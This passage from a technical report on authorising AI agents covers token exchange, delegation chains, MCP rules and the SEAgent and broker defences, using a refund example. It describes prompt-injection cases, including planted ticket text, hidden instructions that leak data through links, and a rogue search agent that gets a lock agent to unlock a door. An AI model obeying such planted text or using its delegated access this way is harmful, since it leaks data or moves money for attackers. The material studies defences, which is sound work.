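2. It computes the permissions that all of them share.
3. It gives the agent a credential limited to those permissions.
4. The agent looks for an answer with that credential and never receives the salary file.

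The alternative is to let the agent read everything and scan its reply for sensitive content before it appears. A scan can miss a salary that the model has reworded, while an agent that never had the file can't leak it. Kolhe states that software can compute the shared permissions in milliseconds but gives no measurements, and Okta's business depends on companies wanting such software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* is more cautious, noting that agents have no standard method for respecting the permissions that a channel's members share. It expects difficulties in any implementation.

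Kolhe also cites four serious flaws from 2025, in products of Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, as examples of authorised retrieval with unauthorised recipients. They only partly support the argument. In the ServiceNow case, an attacker who knew someone's email address could pose as that person, so the failure was in identifying the requester. In the other three, hidden instructions could make an agent send data to an attacker's web address. With Anthropic's Slack connector, for example, the agent put the data into a link, and Slack's preview program delivered it by fetching the page. None of the four involved colleagues reading too much in a shared channel. But the three web-address cases show that an audience check has to count web addresses as recipients, because checking only the list of channel members would have missed those leaks.

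The audience rule also blocks some harmless answers. Suppose Dana asks in the support channel whether refunds are within this month's budget. The agent would have to read accounts that Sam can't open, so it can't reply, even though Sam could safely hear "yes". It would often be better to shrink the audience by replying to Dana privately. PromptQL similarly recommends a private bot or a direct message for sensitive questions.

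The check also cannot cover every future reader. According to Tenable, a new member of a channel can see its earlier messages. If the company adds Sam to the finance channel on Friday, he can read answers that the agent wrote for its members on Monday.

Claude Tag already applies a crude audience rule for outsiders. Anthropic says that in a channel that includes a Slack guest, Claude won't search the workspace or read other channels, because the results could include content that guests can't see. If an administrator has chosen the "Channel only" setting and a guest joins during a conversation, Claude starts over with reduced access at the next message from a member. The rule checks only whether a guest is present, so it doesn't account for differences in access between employees such as Sam and Dana.

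For payments, the audience rule gives an odd result. If a company applied it to every action, Sam's presence in the channel would stop Dana's refund, although watching a payment gives him no power to make one. Its natural use is for reading data, alongside another rule for actions. With an agent limit of 5,000 dollars and both of them in the channel, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Sam asks for 900 dollars | Dana asks for 900 dollars | Useful work it blocks | What the check has to know |
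|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's permissions | Paid | Paid | Only what the agent's account can't do | The agent's limit |
| Requester's permissions | Refused | Paid | Whatever the requester can't do alone | Who asked, and their limit |
| Intersection | Refused | Paid | Whatever the requester or the agent can't do | Who asked, and both limits |
| Least-privileged member | Refused | Refused | Whatever any one member can't do | The members, and the limit of each |
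| Audience | No ruling on the payment | No ruling on the payment | Answers that draw on data closed to any reader | Everyone who will see the answer, and what each may read |

### Giving people more access on purpose

Four of these rules never let Sam do more than he could alone, apart from what the audience rule leaves undecided. That limit can't be right for every case, since computer systems have long given people extra privileges for narrow tasks.

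Unix, the family of operating systems to which Linux is closely related, does this when users change their passwords. The system keeps a scrambled form of everyone's password in a protected file. Sam can't have permission to edit that file, because he could then change other people's entries. He can still change his own password:

1. Sam runs a program called `passwd`. Its file belongs to root, the administrator's account, and carries a mark called setuid.
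2. Because of the mark, the operating system starts the program with two identities. Its real user ID is Sam's, and its effective user ID is root's.
3. The program looks at the real user ID to find out who started it. If Sam names someone else's account, it refuses.
4. After checking his old password, the program writes the new one to the protected file. The operating system looks at the effective user ID, which is root's, and permits the change.

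Databases offer something similar with stored procedures, which are code kept in the database and run by name. A procedure with definer's rights uses its owner's permissions, while one with invoker's rights uses the caller's. A clerk with no access to the payroll table could therefore run a definer's-rights procedure that changes his own bank details. Oracle uses definer's rights unless the programmer chooses otherwise, while PostgreSQL defaults to invoker's rights. PostgreSQL also lets every user run a new procedure until its owner withdraws that right.

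Both designs meet the formal condition for a confused deputy, because the program uses access that its user lacks. What makes them acceptable becomes clearer in symbols. Let `f` be the operation that the program performs with its owner's rights, `x` the values that the requester supplies, and `c` the check on those values. The requester can then cause these effects:

```
reachable(requester) = { f(x) : c(x, requester) is true }

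safe if   reachable(requester) ⊆ I
```

`I` is the set of effects that someone with the authority to decide has allowed this requester to cause. The condition can fail at any of the three symbols.

The operation `f` has to be fixed in advance, because if the requester can change it, the check on the values hardly matters. For example, a setuid program that let Sam open a command line as root would give him full control of the machine.

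If `c` is missing or weak, the operation stays the same but Sam chooses its target. Without the comparison in step 3, `passwd` would let Sam change anybody's password. Hardy's compiler had this flaw because it accepted any file name in its own directory, including the billing file. The check must also rely on facts the requester can't alter. For example, `passwd` gets Sam's identity from the operating system rather than from Sam.

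If nobody has settled `I`, there is nothing to compare the reachable effects with. Someone has to decide which effects are acceptable, have the right to grant that access, and answer for the losses if the program has a bug. They also have to review the decision when the program changes, which nobody did when Hardy's compiler got its licence.

#### A refund that the order record justifies

A finance department could use the same method to let Sam refund more than 100 dollars. It would replace the general refund tool, which accepts an order number and any amount, with one that accepts only an order number:

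```
refund_damaged(order):
    require team(requester) = support
    require warehouse_report(order) = damaged
    require refunds_paid(order) = 0
    require price_paid(order) ≤ 1000
    pay price_paid(order) to the card that paid for the order
```

Sam asks the agent to refund a 900-dollar order that arrived broken. The customer has sent the item back, and the warehouse has recorded it as damaged. The model passes the order number to the tool, every check succeeds, and the customer gets 900 dollars, although Sam's own limit is 100.

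The tool can only refund the full price of one order to the card used to pay for it. The amount comes from the order record, so neither Sam nor the model can choose it. The values must come from records that Sam can't edit. If support staff could enter the warehouse report themselves, Sam would be approving his own refund.

The owner should be whoever sets refund policy, perhaps the head of finance. Dana can't fill that role unless the company has let her pass her limit on to others. The owner accepts the remaining risks that a customer could break an item on purpose, or that Sam could arrange a false report with a friend in the warehouse. The 1,000-dollar ceiling limits the loss on each order, and a daily cap would limit it across orders.

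The checks are effective only if the tool has its own service account and no other tool holds that account's key. Otherwise, the agent could reach the same money by a route with fewer checks. The tool must also handle only one request per order at a time, since two simultaneous runs could both find that no refund had been issued.

The model still chooses which order number to send, and planted text could influence that choice. If Omar emails an instruction to refund his order, at worst he gets a refund for an item the warehouse has already found to be damaged. With the general tool, he might have got any amount up to the limit of its account.

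The method covers only cases that someone has described in advance. If a 900-dollar item has a scratch that lowers its value by 90 dollars, `refund_damaged` would pay too much. The finance department could have the warehouse record the value of the damage, or leave such orders to Dana. The intersection rule can stay in force for everything else. The company has added one narrow operation, "run `refund_damaged`", to the list of things Sam may do, and recorded that decision where software can read it.

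### Enforcing a rule outside the model

Whichever rule a company chooses, the software that applies it has to cover every route by which the agent can act. Anthropic's Agent Proxy, for example, checks Claude Tag's outgoing requests. Anthropic says this includes requests from code that Claude writes and runs in its sandbox, so Claude can't get around the proxy by writing a program. Connections that don't use HTTP, such as a database's own protocol, are blocked. But GitHub requests go through a separate proxy, and web searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside the Agent Proxy rules. An administrator has to check all three to know what Claude can reach.

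Agent Proxy decides from the channel's settings and the destination, one request at a time. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, propose a framework called SEAgent that also looks at what happened earlier in the run. It uses mandatory access control, a form of control in which a system enforces central rules regardless of what its users or programs would prefer. It works in this way:

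1. Before the agents start work, someone labels each tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels show, for example, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results come from a trustworthy source.
2. During a run, SEAgent records the flow of information as a graph. If a user writes to an agent and the agent calls a tool, the graph has a line from the user to the agent and another from the agent to the tool.
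3. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. A policy describes a path through the graph and the labels along it.
4. The first policy that matches decides whether SEAgent allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

One SEAgent policy blocks any call to a sensitive tool if the path to it began with an unverified agent. Ji and colleagues tested it on a confused deputy attack involving two agents. A user installs a web search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions tell it to have another agent unlock the front door before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it messages the smart-lock agent, which unlocks the door. With SEAgent running, the graph shows a path from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call. Ji and colleagues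 tested only this one case because they had no large benchmark for such attacks.

#### Tests against planted instructions

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against instructions planted in tool results and documents, using two existing collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They compared it with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that separates tools from each other and lets a language model plan which ones to use.

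| Test | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all attacks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned documents, money | 49.67% | 51.06% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned documents, physical harm | 80.00% | 54.55% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned documents, data security | 58.29% | 42.98% | 0% |

The figures are attack success rates. For IsolateGPT, the rows on poisoned documents cover documents that reached the planning model. When the documents reached only the separated parts, 3 to 6 percent of attacks succeeded. IsolateGPT did well on most attacks but failed about half the time once an attacker's text reached the model that made the security decisions, which is good evidence for keeping those decisions out of a model.

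SEAgent's zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Its policies block certain combinations of labels, so any attack with those labels fails automatically. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels, then corrected them by hand while they could see the benchmark's tools. A company with hundreds of tools would have to label its own correctly, and mislabeling one sensitive tool as "low" would let attacks through. The researchers describe their four kinds of protection as a starting set that users should extend.

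#### What SEAgent costs

The policy check takes very little time. In tests with several cooperating agents, it took an average of 0.006 seconds in a travel scenario and 0.003 seconds in a mortgage scenario. These tests had no labels and enforced no policies, so they measured only the time.

Most of SEAgent's overhead comes from its memory. After each round, SEAgent clears what the agent has read so that planted text can't carry over, and a model then picks the earlier entries the next request needs. On API-Bank, a set of short tasks, this increased the text the model processed by about 35 percent for tasks with one tool, and the time from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds. In the multi-agent scenarios, where conversations were longer, SEAgent used 32 to 39 percent less text than the baseline.

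Ji and colleagues call the effect on the quality of the agent's work modest. The agent was correct in 68.29 percent of API-Bank tasks with the memory in use, compared with 72.97 percent without SEAgent. But a company would notice the drop in tasks with two tools, where accuracy fell from 74.39 to 50 percent.

SEAgent rarely blocked legitimate work in these tests. In a version of API-Bank without the memory, it stopped two tasks, both of which had the agent consult Wikipedia and then record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. That would also remove the protection against text planted in Wikipedia articles, most of which anyone can edit.

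Dana's agent would have this problem all the time, because its job is to read tickets, which may come from customers, and pay refunds. SEAgent's standard policy doesn't let text from an untrusted outside source lead to a sensitive action, so it would block most legitimate refunds along with the fraudulent ones. The company could have SEAgent ask the user each time, but the user can then choose to allow the same pattern permanently, and SEAgent writes a new rule that overrides the old one. If Dana chose that option after one genuine ticket, later tickets on the same path, including Sam's, would go through without a question. A tool such as `refund_damaged` handles this case better, because it checks the facts in the ticket regardless of where the ticket came from.

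#### Why SEAgent would let Sam's request through

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request, which differs from the confused-deputy condition. When Sam openly asks for 900 dollars, paying 900 dollars is the minimum, so it isn't privilege escalation under their definition.

Ji and colleagues do consider malicious users, in a smart-home example where a guest tries to get the agent to open the front door. SEAgent keeps each user's history separate so that a guest's words can't enter the owner's conversation. Ji and colleagues ran no further experiments on this kind of attack. Separate histories would stop Sam from steering a run of Dana's, but they don't determine what he may ask for in a run of his own.

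A different policy could fill part of the gap. SEAgent can match patterns in the values of a call, so an operator could block refunds with three or more digits before the decimal point. That would limit both Sam and Dana to 99.99 dollars. To give them different limits, a policy would have to refer to the user. The graph already has a point for the user at the start of each run, but SEAgent's policy language has terms only for agents, tools and databases, and its labels don't cover people. Someone would have to extend the language and the labels, and supply each requester's verified identity and limit.

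## Passing the requester's identity along a chain of agents and services

The payment system can enforce Sam's 100-dollar limit only if his identity arrives with the request. That is simple when Sam signs in to the payment system himself and one agent attaches his token. But when a company divides work among several agents, each passing part of a task to the next, Sam's identity can get lost.

### How the requester disappears

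*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, follows a request along a chain of agents and services. The chain starts with a coordinating agent, which splits a task into parts and hands them to sub-agents.

1. A user asks the coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The coordinating agent reads the messages. One of them contains text that asks for a payment.
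3. The coordinating agent gives the payment to a finance sub-agent, without passing on that the user authorised it only to read.
4. The sub-agent sends the payment to the payment service with a valid credential.
5. The payment service recognises the credential and pays.

Each party has only part of the information:

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The summary at the end | Any sign of the payment, unless the agent mentions it |
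| Coordinating agent | The user's request and the text of every message | A reliable way to separate the user's instructions from a stranger's |
| Finance sub-agent | A task written by the coordinating agent | The user's original request and the source of the payment instruction |
| Payment service | A valid credential, an amount and a payee | The user's identity and everything that happened before the call |

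Sam's refund can take the same route without any planted text. Suppose the company splits Dana's agent into a support agent, which talks to staff and has no access to payments, and a finance agent, which makes refunds through a service account with a limit of 5,000 dollars. Sam asks the support agent for 900 dollars, and the support agent sends the finance agent the message "Refund 900 dollars on order 4417." The amount is within the service account's limit, so the payment system pays.

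*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this a confused deputy between agents. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent to take the forbidden action.

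The support agent could add "Sam from support is asking" to its message, but a manipulated agent could write "Dana" instead, and the message never reaches the payment system anyway.

Commercial platforms don't necessarily preserve the requester's identity either. Surapani and colleagues studied the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where each agent runs under a role, which is a set of permissions in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's software checks every call against the role, but the role doesn't identify the human behind the request. When one agent calls another, it uses its role's permissions, not a narrower set based on what the user delegated.

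### Exchanging one token for another

In OAuth, an authorisation server, often the company's login service, issues tokens. A program presents its token to a service, which decides what the token allows. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which contain named values called claims. The authorisation server signs each token, so if an agent changed "sam" to "dana" in one, the signature would no longer match.

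When Sam logs in to the support agent, it receives a token with his name. That token is for the support agent, though, and the payment system should refuse it. The finance agent needs a new token that still names Sam but is for the payment system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a way to get one as RFC 8693. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines the main fields of the request:

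| Field | What it contains | In the finance agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | A token for the person on whose behalf the program is asking | The token with Sam's name that the support agent passed on |
| `actor_token` | A token for the program that will act | The finance agent's own token |
| `audience` or `resource` | The service where the program will use the new token, as a name or a web address | `payments` |
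| `scope` | The rights the program wants | `refunds:create` |

Sam's request needs two exchanges:

1. The support agent sends the authorisation server Sam's token and its own. It receives a token for the finance agent, which names Sam as the subject and the support agent as the actor.
2. The support agent passes this token to the finance agent along with the task.
3. The finance agent sends that token and its own to the authorisation server, and asks for a token for the payment system.
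4. The finance agent attaches the new token to the refund request.

Decoded, the last token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "sam@example.com",
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796126460,
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

- `iss` is the authorisation server that issued the token.
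- `sub` is the subject, Sam, for whom the agents are working.
- `aud` is the audience, the only service that should accept the token.
- `scope` lists the rights, here the right to create refunds.
- `exp` is the time when the token expires, in seconds since the start of 1970.
- `act` names the actor, the finance agent. The `act` inside it names the support agent, which acted earlier.

The token doesn't include Sam's limit, so the payment system looks up `sam@example.com`, finds a limit of 100 dollars and refuses 900. The same token also identifies the finance agent, so the payment system can look up the agent's limit too and apply the intersection rule.

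The optional `may_act` claim identifies who may join the chain. If Sam's login token contains `"may_act": { "sub": "support-agent" }`, the authorisation server can use it to decide whether the program requesting the exchange may act for Sam. Without this claim, the server must rely on its own policy. Jones also warns that if the server doesn't verify which program is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

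If a program names two services and two scopes in one token request, it is asking for both scopes at both services. Suppose the finance agent needs to read orders and create refunds. If it requests `read` and `create` for the order system and the payment system together, the token may also let it create orders. It should request a separate token for each service.

### Delegation and impersonation

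Tokens can represent an agent's work for Sam as delegation or as impersonation. In delegation, the agent acts for Sam but keeps its own identity, as in the token above. In impersonation, the agent acts as Sam, and the token that reaches the payment system contains only his name.

Under RFC 8693, a program that sends a subject token without an actor token can only get impersonation. Sending both doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorisation server decides whether the new token names both parties.

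Either form would stop Sam's 900-dollar refund, since `sub` is Sam in both cases. The difference matters when the company wants to treat agents differently from people. With delegation, it could let Sam issue refunds of 100 dollars himself but allow the finance agent only 50 on his behalf. With impersonation, the payment system can't distinguish Sam from the agent, and its records will show that Sam made the payment.

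Impersonation works with an older payment system that only recognises users, because the system can accept the token without any changes. The authorisation server can also restrict the token, for example to a short period or a single use. Dana's original agent impersonated her without restriction, sending her login with everybody's requests. Impersonating Sam is much safer, because it gives him only the limit he already has.

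### Earlier agents in the chain don't count

The token lists the support agent as an earlier actor, but the payment system must not use that entry to decide whether to pay. Jones states that a service must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only".

Suppose the company bans payments on any request handled by an outside supplier's chatbot. Sam asks the chatbot for a refund, and it passes his request to the finance agent, which calls the payment system. The inner `act` claim names the chatbot, but a payment system that follows the standard can't refuse the refund for that reason.

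The company can still enforce its rule during the exchange. When the finance agent exchanges the token it received, the chatbot is that token's current actor, so the authorisation server may take the chatbot into account and refuse to issue a token for payments. If there were another agent between the chatbot and the finance agent, the chatbot would already be an earlier actor by then, and the server would have to apply the rule one exchange sooner, for example by removing the right to create refunds.

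This gets harder as chains grow. Let `P(x)` be the set of actions that x may perform, and suppose that Sam's request passes through agents `A₁` to `Aₙ`. The company may want to allow only what everyone in the chain may do, but the last service can check only Sam and the last agent:

```
What the company may want      P(Sam) ∩ P(A₁) ∩ … ∩ P(Aₙ)
What the last service checks   P(Sam) ∩ P(Aₙ)
```

To prevent privilege escalation, the authorisation server has to remove any permissions that each agent isn't allowed to use as the token moves along the chain. RFC 8693 allows narrower tokens but doesn't require every exchange to produce one. An agent that makes several exchanges may also appear several times in the chain, and the standard has no explicit rule for merging those entries.

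### Putting the amount in the token

The scope `refunds:create` covers a refund of 80 dollars as well as one of 900. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a more precise alternative, RFC 9396. Instead of asking to make payments in general, a program can ask to transfer 45 euros to one merchant. It describes the action in a field called `authorization_details`:

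```
"authorization_details": [ {
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "locations": ["https://payments.example.com"],
  "order": "4417",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "80.00" }
} ]
```

The authorisation server shows Sam these details and asks for his consent. If he agrees, the server can put them in the token, and the payment system compares them with the refund request. A planted sentence might still lead the finance agent to request a refund of 900 dollars or a refund for a different order, but neither request would match the token.

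If the finance agent asks for a token for 900 dollars and Sam consents, his consent proves only that he wants the money. The authorisation server or the payment system still has to check the amount against his 100-dollar limit.

Sam might also be able to change the details, because the usual OAuth process sends the request through his browser, where he could replace 80 with 900. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require programs to protect the request if this is a concern, for example by signing it or sending the details directly to the authorisation server.

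In a chain of agents, the authorisation server must also decide whether a new request is for more or less than the earlier one. Amounts are easy to compare, since a refund of 80 dollars is less than one of 900. But an 80-dollar refund on another order is a different right, even though the amount is smaller. Permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, there is no standardised way to compare two arbitrary requests, so whoever defines a type such as `refund` has to write the rules for comparing it.

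Programs also need to find out which details a service expects. RFC 9396 has no standard description of each type of detail, so developers have to agree on this in advance. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to look up the description, and a standard error for requests that lack necessary details.

### Why an MCP server may not forward Sam's token

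Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund", and the client is the agent's side of the connection.

Suppose the refund tool runs on an MCP server and the agent sends the server a token with Sam's name. The server could forward this token to the payment system. This would preserve Sam's identity, and nobody would have to set up a token exchange.

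The MCP project's June 2025 rules forbid servers from forwarding the tokens they receive. A server must refuse tokens that weren't issued for it and use a separate token to call another service. Forwarding works only if several services accept the same token, and then each of them could use it at the others. For example, an attacker who took over the MCP server that looks up orders could use Sam's token to make refunds. The payment system also couldn't distinguish the agent's requests from the MCP server's.

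According to Surapani and colleagues, the July 2026 version of MCP requires clients to name the server they want a token for. It also lets clients start with few rights and ask for more when a server reports that they aren't enough. These rules cover the connection between the client and the MCP server, but not how the server should identify Sam to the payment system.

A server can therefore obey the ban and still lose Sam's identity. Its developer could use token exchange to get a payment token that names Sam, or give the server its own account with a limit of 5,000 dollars. The second option is often less work, but it brings back the original problem, because Sam's request runs on the server's access instead of his own.

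### Drafts for agents that act for users

Since 2025, several groups have been working on standards for longer chains. Much of this work consists of Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft is not a standard, even if it is written like one, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weak treatment of earlier actors in RFC 8693. Prasad and colleagues point out that the standard lacks common rules for extending a chain from one exchange to the next and checking it. Their draft defines six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain a token reveals. For example, a company might want to hide its internal agents from an outside service. The June 2026 version expires on 17 December.

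In April, the IETF (2026) posted a related draft that contains six such profiles and specifies when a service may treat the nested actors as authoritative. If the payment system and the authorisation server both followed such a profile, the payment system could refuse Sam's refund because the request had passed through the supplier's chatbot. That version of the draft expired on 27 October.

Several kinds of OAuth token can mention an actor, but there is no consistent way to describe one or to indicate whether it is a person, an agent or another program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses this gap. McGuinness submitted the draft as an individual, and its April version expired on 1 November.

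The draft with the widest coverage is AI Agent Authentication and Authorization (AIMS). Surapani and colleagues report that it addresses identity, the user's context and audit duties together, but that no IETF working group had adopted it by mid-August. Even OAuth 2.1, the updated version of OAuth that MCP's rules are based on, was still a draft, and its working group planned to submit it for final review in December 2026.

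Reid and colleagues are more optimistic and say that mature standards can already link an agent's actions to an accountable person, but they are discussing a single organisation that controls all its agents. Surapani and colleagues also find that existing tools work fairly well there, and that the tools fail when a chain crosses into another organisation with its own login service and logs. Dana's company could build Sam's two-agent chain with RFC 8693 today. If the finance agent belonged to an outside accounting firm, the two companies would have to agree on many of the rules themselves.

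### What a correct token can't guarantee

A valid token doesn't prove that the person wanted the action. Suppose Sam asks the support agent to sort out order 4417, for which the customer wants a replacement. The agent misunderstands and has the finance agent refund $80. The token names Sam, the refund is within his limit, and every signature is correct. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't solve this, because a signature shows that the key holder delegated authority, but a model decided how to use it. They suggest asking a human before consequential actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

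The token also doesn't show which text influenced the model. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, but it can't detect that the request came from an invitation, so it must either block all outside emails or allow this one. A check inside the coordinating agent's software can identify where the text came from, but a sub-agent that calls the email service directly would bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

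The agent's software can also attach the wrong person's token. If the support agent is talking to Sam and Dana at the same time, it holds a token for each of them. A bug could make it send Sam's 900-dollar request with Dana's token, and the authorisation server would not detect the error.

Finally, a token restricts nothing if the service ignores its claims. The payment system might verify the signature and the scope but never read `authorization_details`. It would then pay out 900 dollars on a token for 80. Lodderstedt and colleagues assign enforcement to the authorisation server and the service together, so the company also has to change the payment system to compare those details with each request. The system has to check `act` too if the company wants agents to have lower limits than people.

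### An experiment with hijacked agents

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests how well a chain of restricted tokens keeps an agent within its delegated authority, assuming an attacker fully controls what the model writes.

They began with a simulated system based on what they regard as common practice. One agent receives a broad credential and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools, and the model decides what is allowed. Four attacks succeeded against it:

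- Planted text made an agent misuse access that it legitimately had.
- An attacker stole a token and used it elsewhere.
- Planted text led an agent to use permissions that its task didn't require.
- An attacker took over a sub-agent that had more access than it needed.

Dantuluri and Sundi then examined four widely used systems. They ran the attacks on LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of two other agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's specification. By default, the three frameworks met none of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing access at every step and making decisions outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic's audit also found that LangGraph does not authorise individual calls by default. MCP met some requirements in part, but it has no mechanism for narrowing access from one agent to the next.

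The rating for MCP assumes that servers follow the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 public MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40 percent offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in their OAuth implementation.

#### The broker

As a remedy, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. In the terms of Sam's request, it works as follows:

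1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker. The original token represents what Sam has granted.
2. When the support agent delegates to the finance agent, the broker issues a new short-lived token. It can remove rights but never add any, and only the finance agent can use it.
3. The finance agent sends every tool call to the broker.
4. The broker checks the token's signature, holder and restrictions and whether anyone has revoked it, without consulting a model.
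5. It records the call together with the chain of delegation.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocked all four attacks. It also withstood 11 direct attempts to defeat it, such as removing a restriction from a token, and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent under an attacker's control could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 with the broad credential. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, far less than a model needs to write an answer.

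The figures 8,100 and 1.5 mostly reflect how the experiment was set up, since a broad credential permits everything by definition and the broker permits exactly the assigned task. The tests against forged and altered tokens are more informative, because a programming mistake could have let some through. One attack worked, as the researchers had expected. An attacker who can present the finance agent's identity can use its stolen token, so the protection is only as good as the method for identifying agents.

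The claim to have blocked the confused deputy also needs qualifying, because the broker stops a hijacked agent from going outside its task but not from doing harm within it. If Dana delegates the task of paying refunds from today's tickets, the refund requested in Sam's planted ticket falls within that task. The simulation also represented each action as a tool and a resource, such as "refund" and "order 4417", so the company would have to add a restriction on the amount to stop Sam at 100 dollars.

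The experiment did not use a live model, and the researchers have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks or published its code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The experiment supports the claim that software can keep a manipulated agent within a narrow grant with little delay. It does not show how much work it would take to define such grants for a real company's tasks.

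### Withdrawing permission in the middle of a task

Suppose Sam requests an 80-dollar refund for a customer, who decides a minute later to keep the item. Sam cancels the request, but the finance agent may already hold a valid token and could still issue the refund. The same problem arises if the company removes Sam's access while an agent is still working for him.

Token exchange doesn't solve this by itself. Jones describes an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. If the authorisation server revokes Sam's first token, the tokens agents obtained with it may remain valid. Jones says passing on the revocation may be desirable but leaves this to each implementation.

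Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts one minute. But a chain can extend the delay. If every token lasts for a time `L`, the server makes `n` exchanges, and it doesn't check whether someone has revoked an earlier token, access can continue for almost this long after the revocation:

```
longest delay ≈ n × L
```

If each exchange issues a one-hour token, the support agent could obtain one just before the company removes Sam's access, and the finance agent could exchange it for another almost an hour later. The authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlive the one it replaces.

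For faster revocation, the payment system can check with the authorisation server that a token is still active before it pays. OAuth's standard for this is token introspection. It adds a request to every payment, and it only helps if the authorisation server has a record that the later token depends on the revoked one. Similarly, the broker handles every call, so it can refuse a token as soon as someone revokes that token or an earlier one in the chain. Dantuluri and Sundi included this case in their 11 attacks, and the broker refused the token.

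Neither method detects that a task has changed. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight, then cancels while a sub-agent is preparing to pay. The payment token might remain valid for several more minutes, because it expires at a set time even if the task ends sooner. They found no standard mechanism in the literature for ending that authority when the user cancels. A company would have to connect Sam's cancel button to the authorisation server.

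Reid and colleagues recommend that a change in permissions interrupt running agents, and that software check authority again before each sensitive action, especially after a delay or a handover. Sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the coordinating agent, so the shutdown signal should also go to them. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving every sub-agent a time limit and capping how many can run at once, in case that signal fails.

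A signal can arrive too late even if it works perfectly. If the finance agent sends the refund two seconds before Sam cancels, revoking the agent's token won't bring the money back, so the company needs a way to reverse the payment.

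## Approvals, and work that runs with nobody present

A company can't easily recover a refund, so it may want the agent to ask a person before paying one. Whether this holds Sam to his limit depends on whom the agent asks. If it asks Sam to confirm 900 dollars on order 4417, he will say yes, because he wanted the refund. The payment then goes out on Dana's access, as before.

### Whose approval counts

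Sam's approval adds no authority, since he can't grant a right he doesn't have, but it does protect against the agent's mistakes. If he asked for a replacement and the agent prepared a refund, he can stop it. Asking the person who started the run also gives some protection against planted text. When Dana has the agent work through the tickets and it asks her to confirm a 900 dollar refund because of text in Sam's ticket, she may notice that finance never approved it.

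Dana's approval supplies the authority Sam lacks. She uses her own limit on one refund she has looked at, without extending that limit to the support team. She again has to answer support's requests, which the agent was supposed to spare her, but approving a refund takes less time than entering it.

Her approval can't protect the company from Dana herself. She could approve a refund for a friend, or someone could have taken over her account. An independent colleague in finance guards against that, and matters most when Dana is the requester, since she would otherwise be approving her own request. The colleague also needs enough authority, or Sam could ask another support worker with a 100-dollar limit. With `P(x)` again standing for what x may do alone, the two requirements for an action `a` are:

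```
a ∈ P(approver)
approver ≠ requester
```

The first line stops Sam from approving his own 900-dollar refund, and the second stops Dana from approving hers. A company might apply the second line only above, say, 2,000 dollars, because it takes up a second person's time.

GitHub applies the second requirement to Copilot, its AI programming assistant, which can write a change and open a pull request when a developer asks. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, that developer's approval doesn't count towards them, so another reviewer has to approve. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this keeps the review independent. Without the rule, a developer could get around code review by having Copilot write the change and then approving it.

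### What an approval has to specify

Suppose Dana approves Sam's refund. The software that releases the payment needs a record of exactly what she agreed to:

```
agent       finance-agent
requester   sam@example.com
action      refund order 4417 to the card that paid for it
amount      900.00 USD
approver    dana@example.com
expires     15:30 today
uses        1
```

It pays only if the request matches every line. Each line prevents a different failure:

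| If the record leaves out | This could happen |
|---|---|
| The agent | Another agent that obtains the approval uses it |
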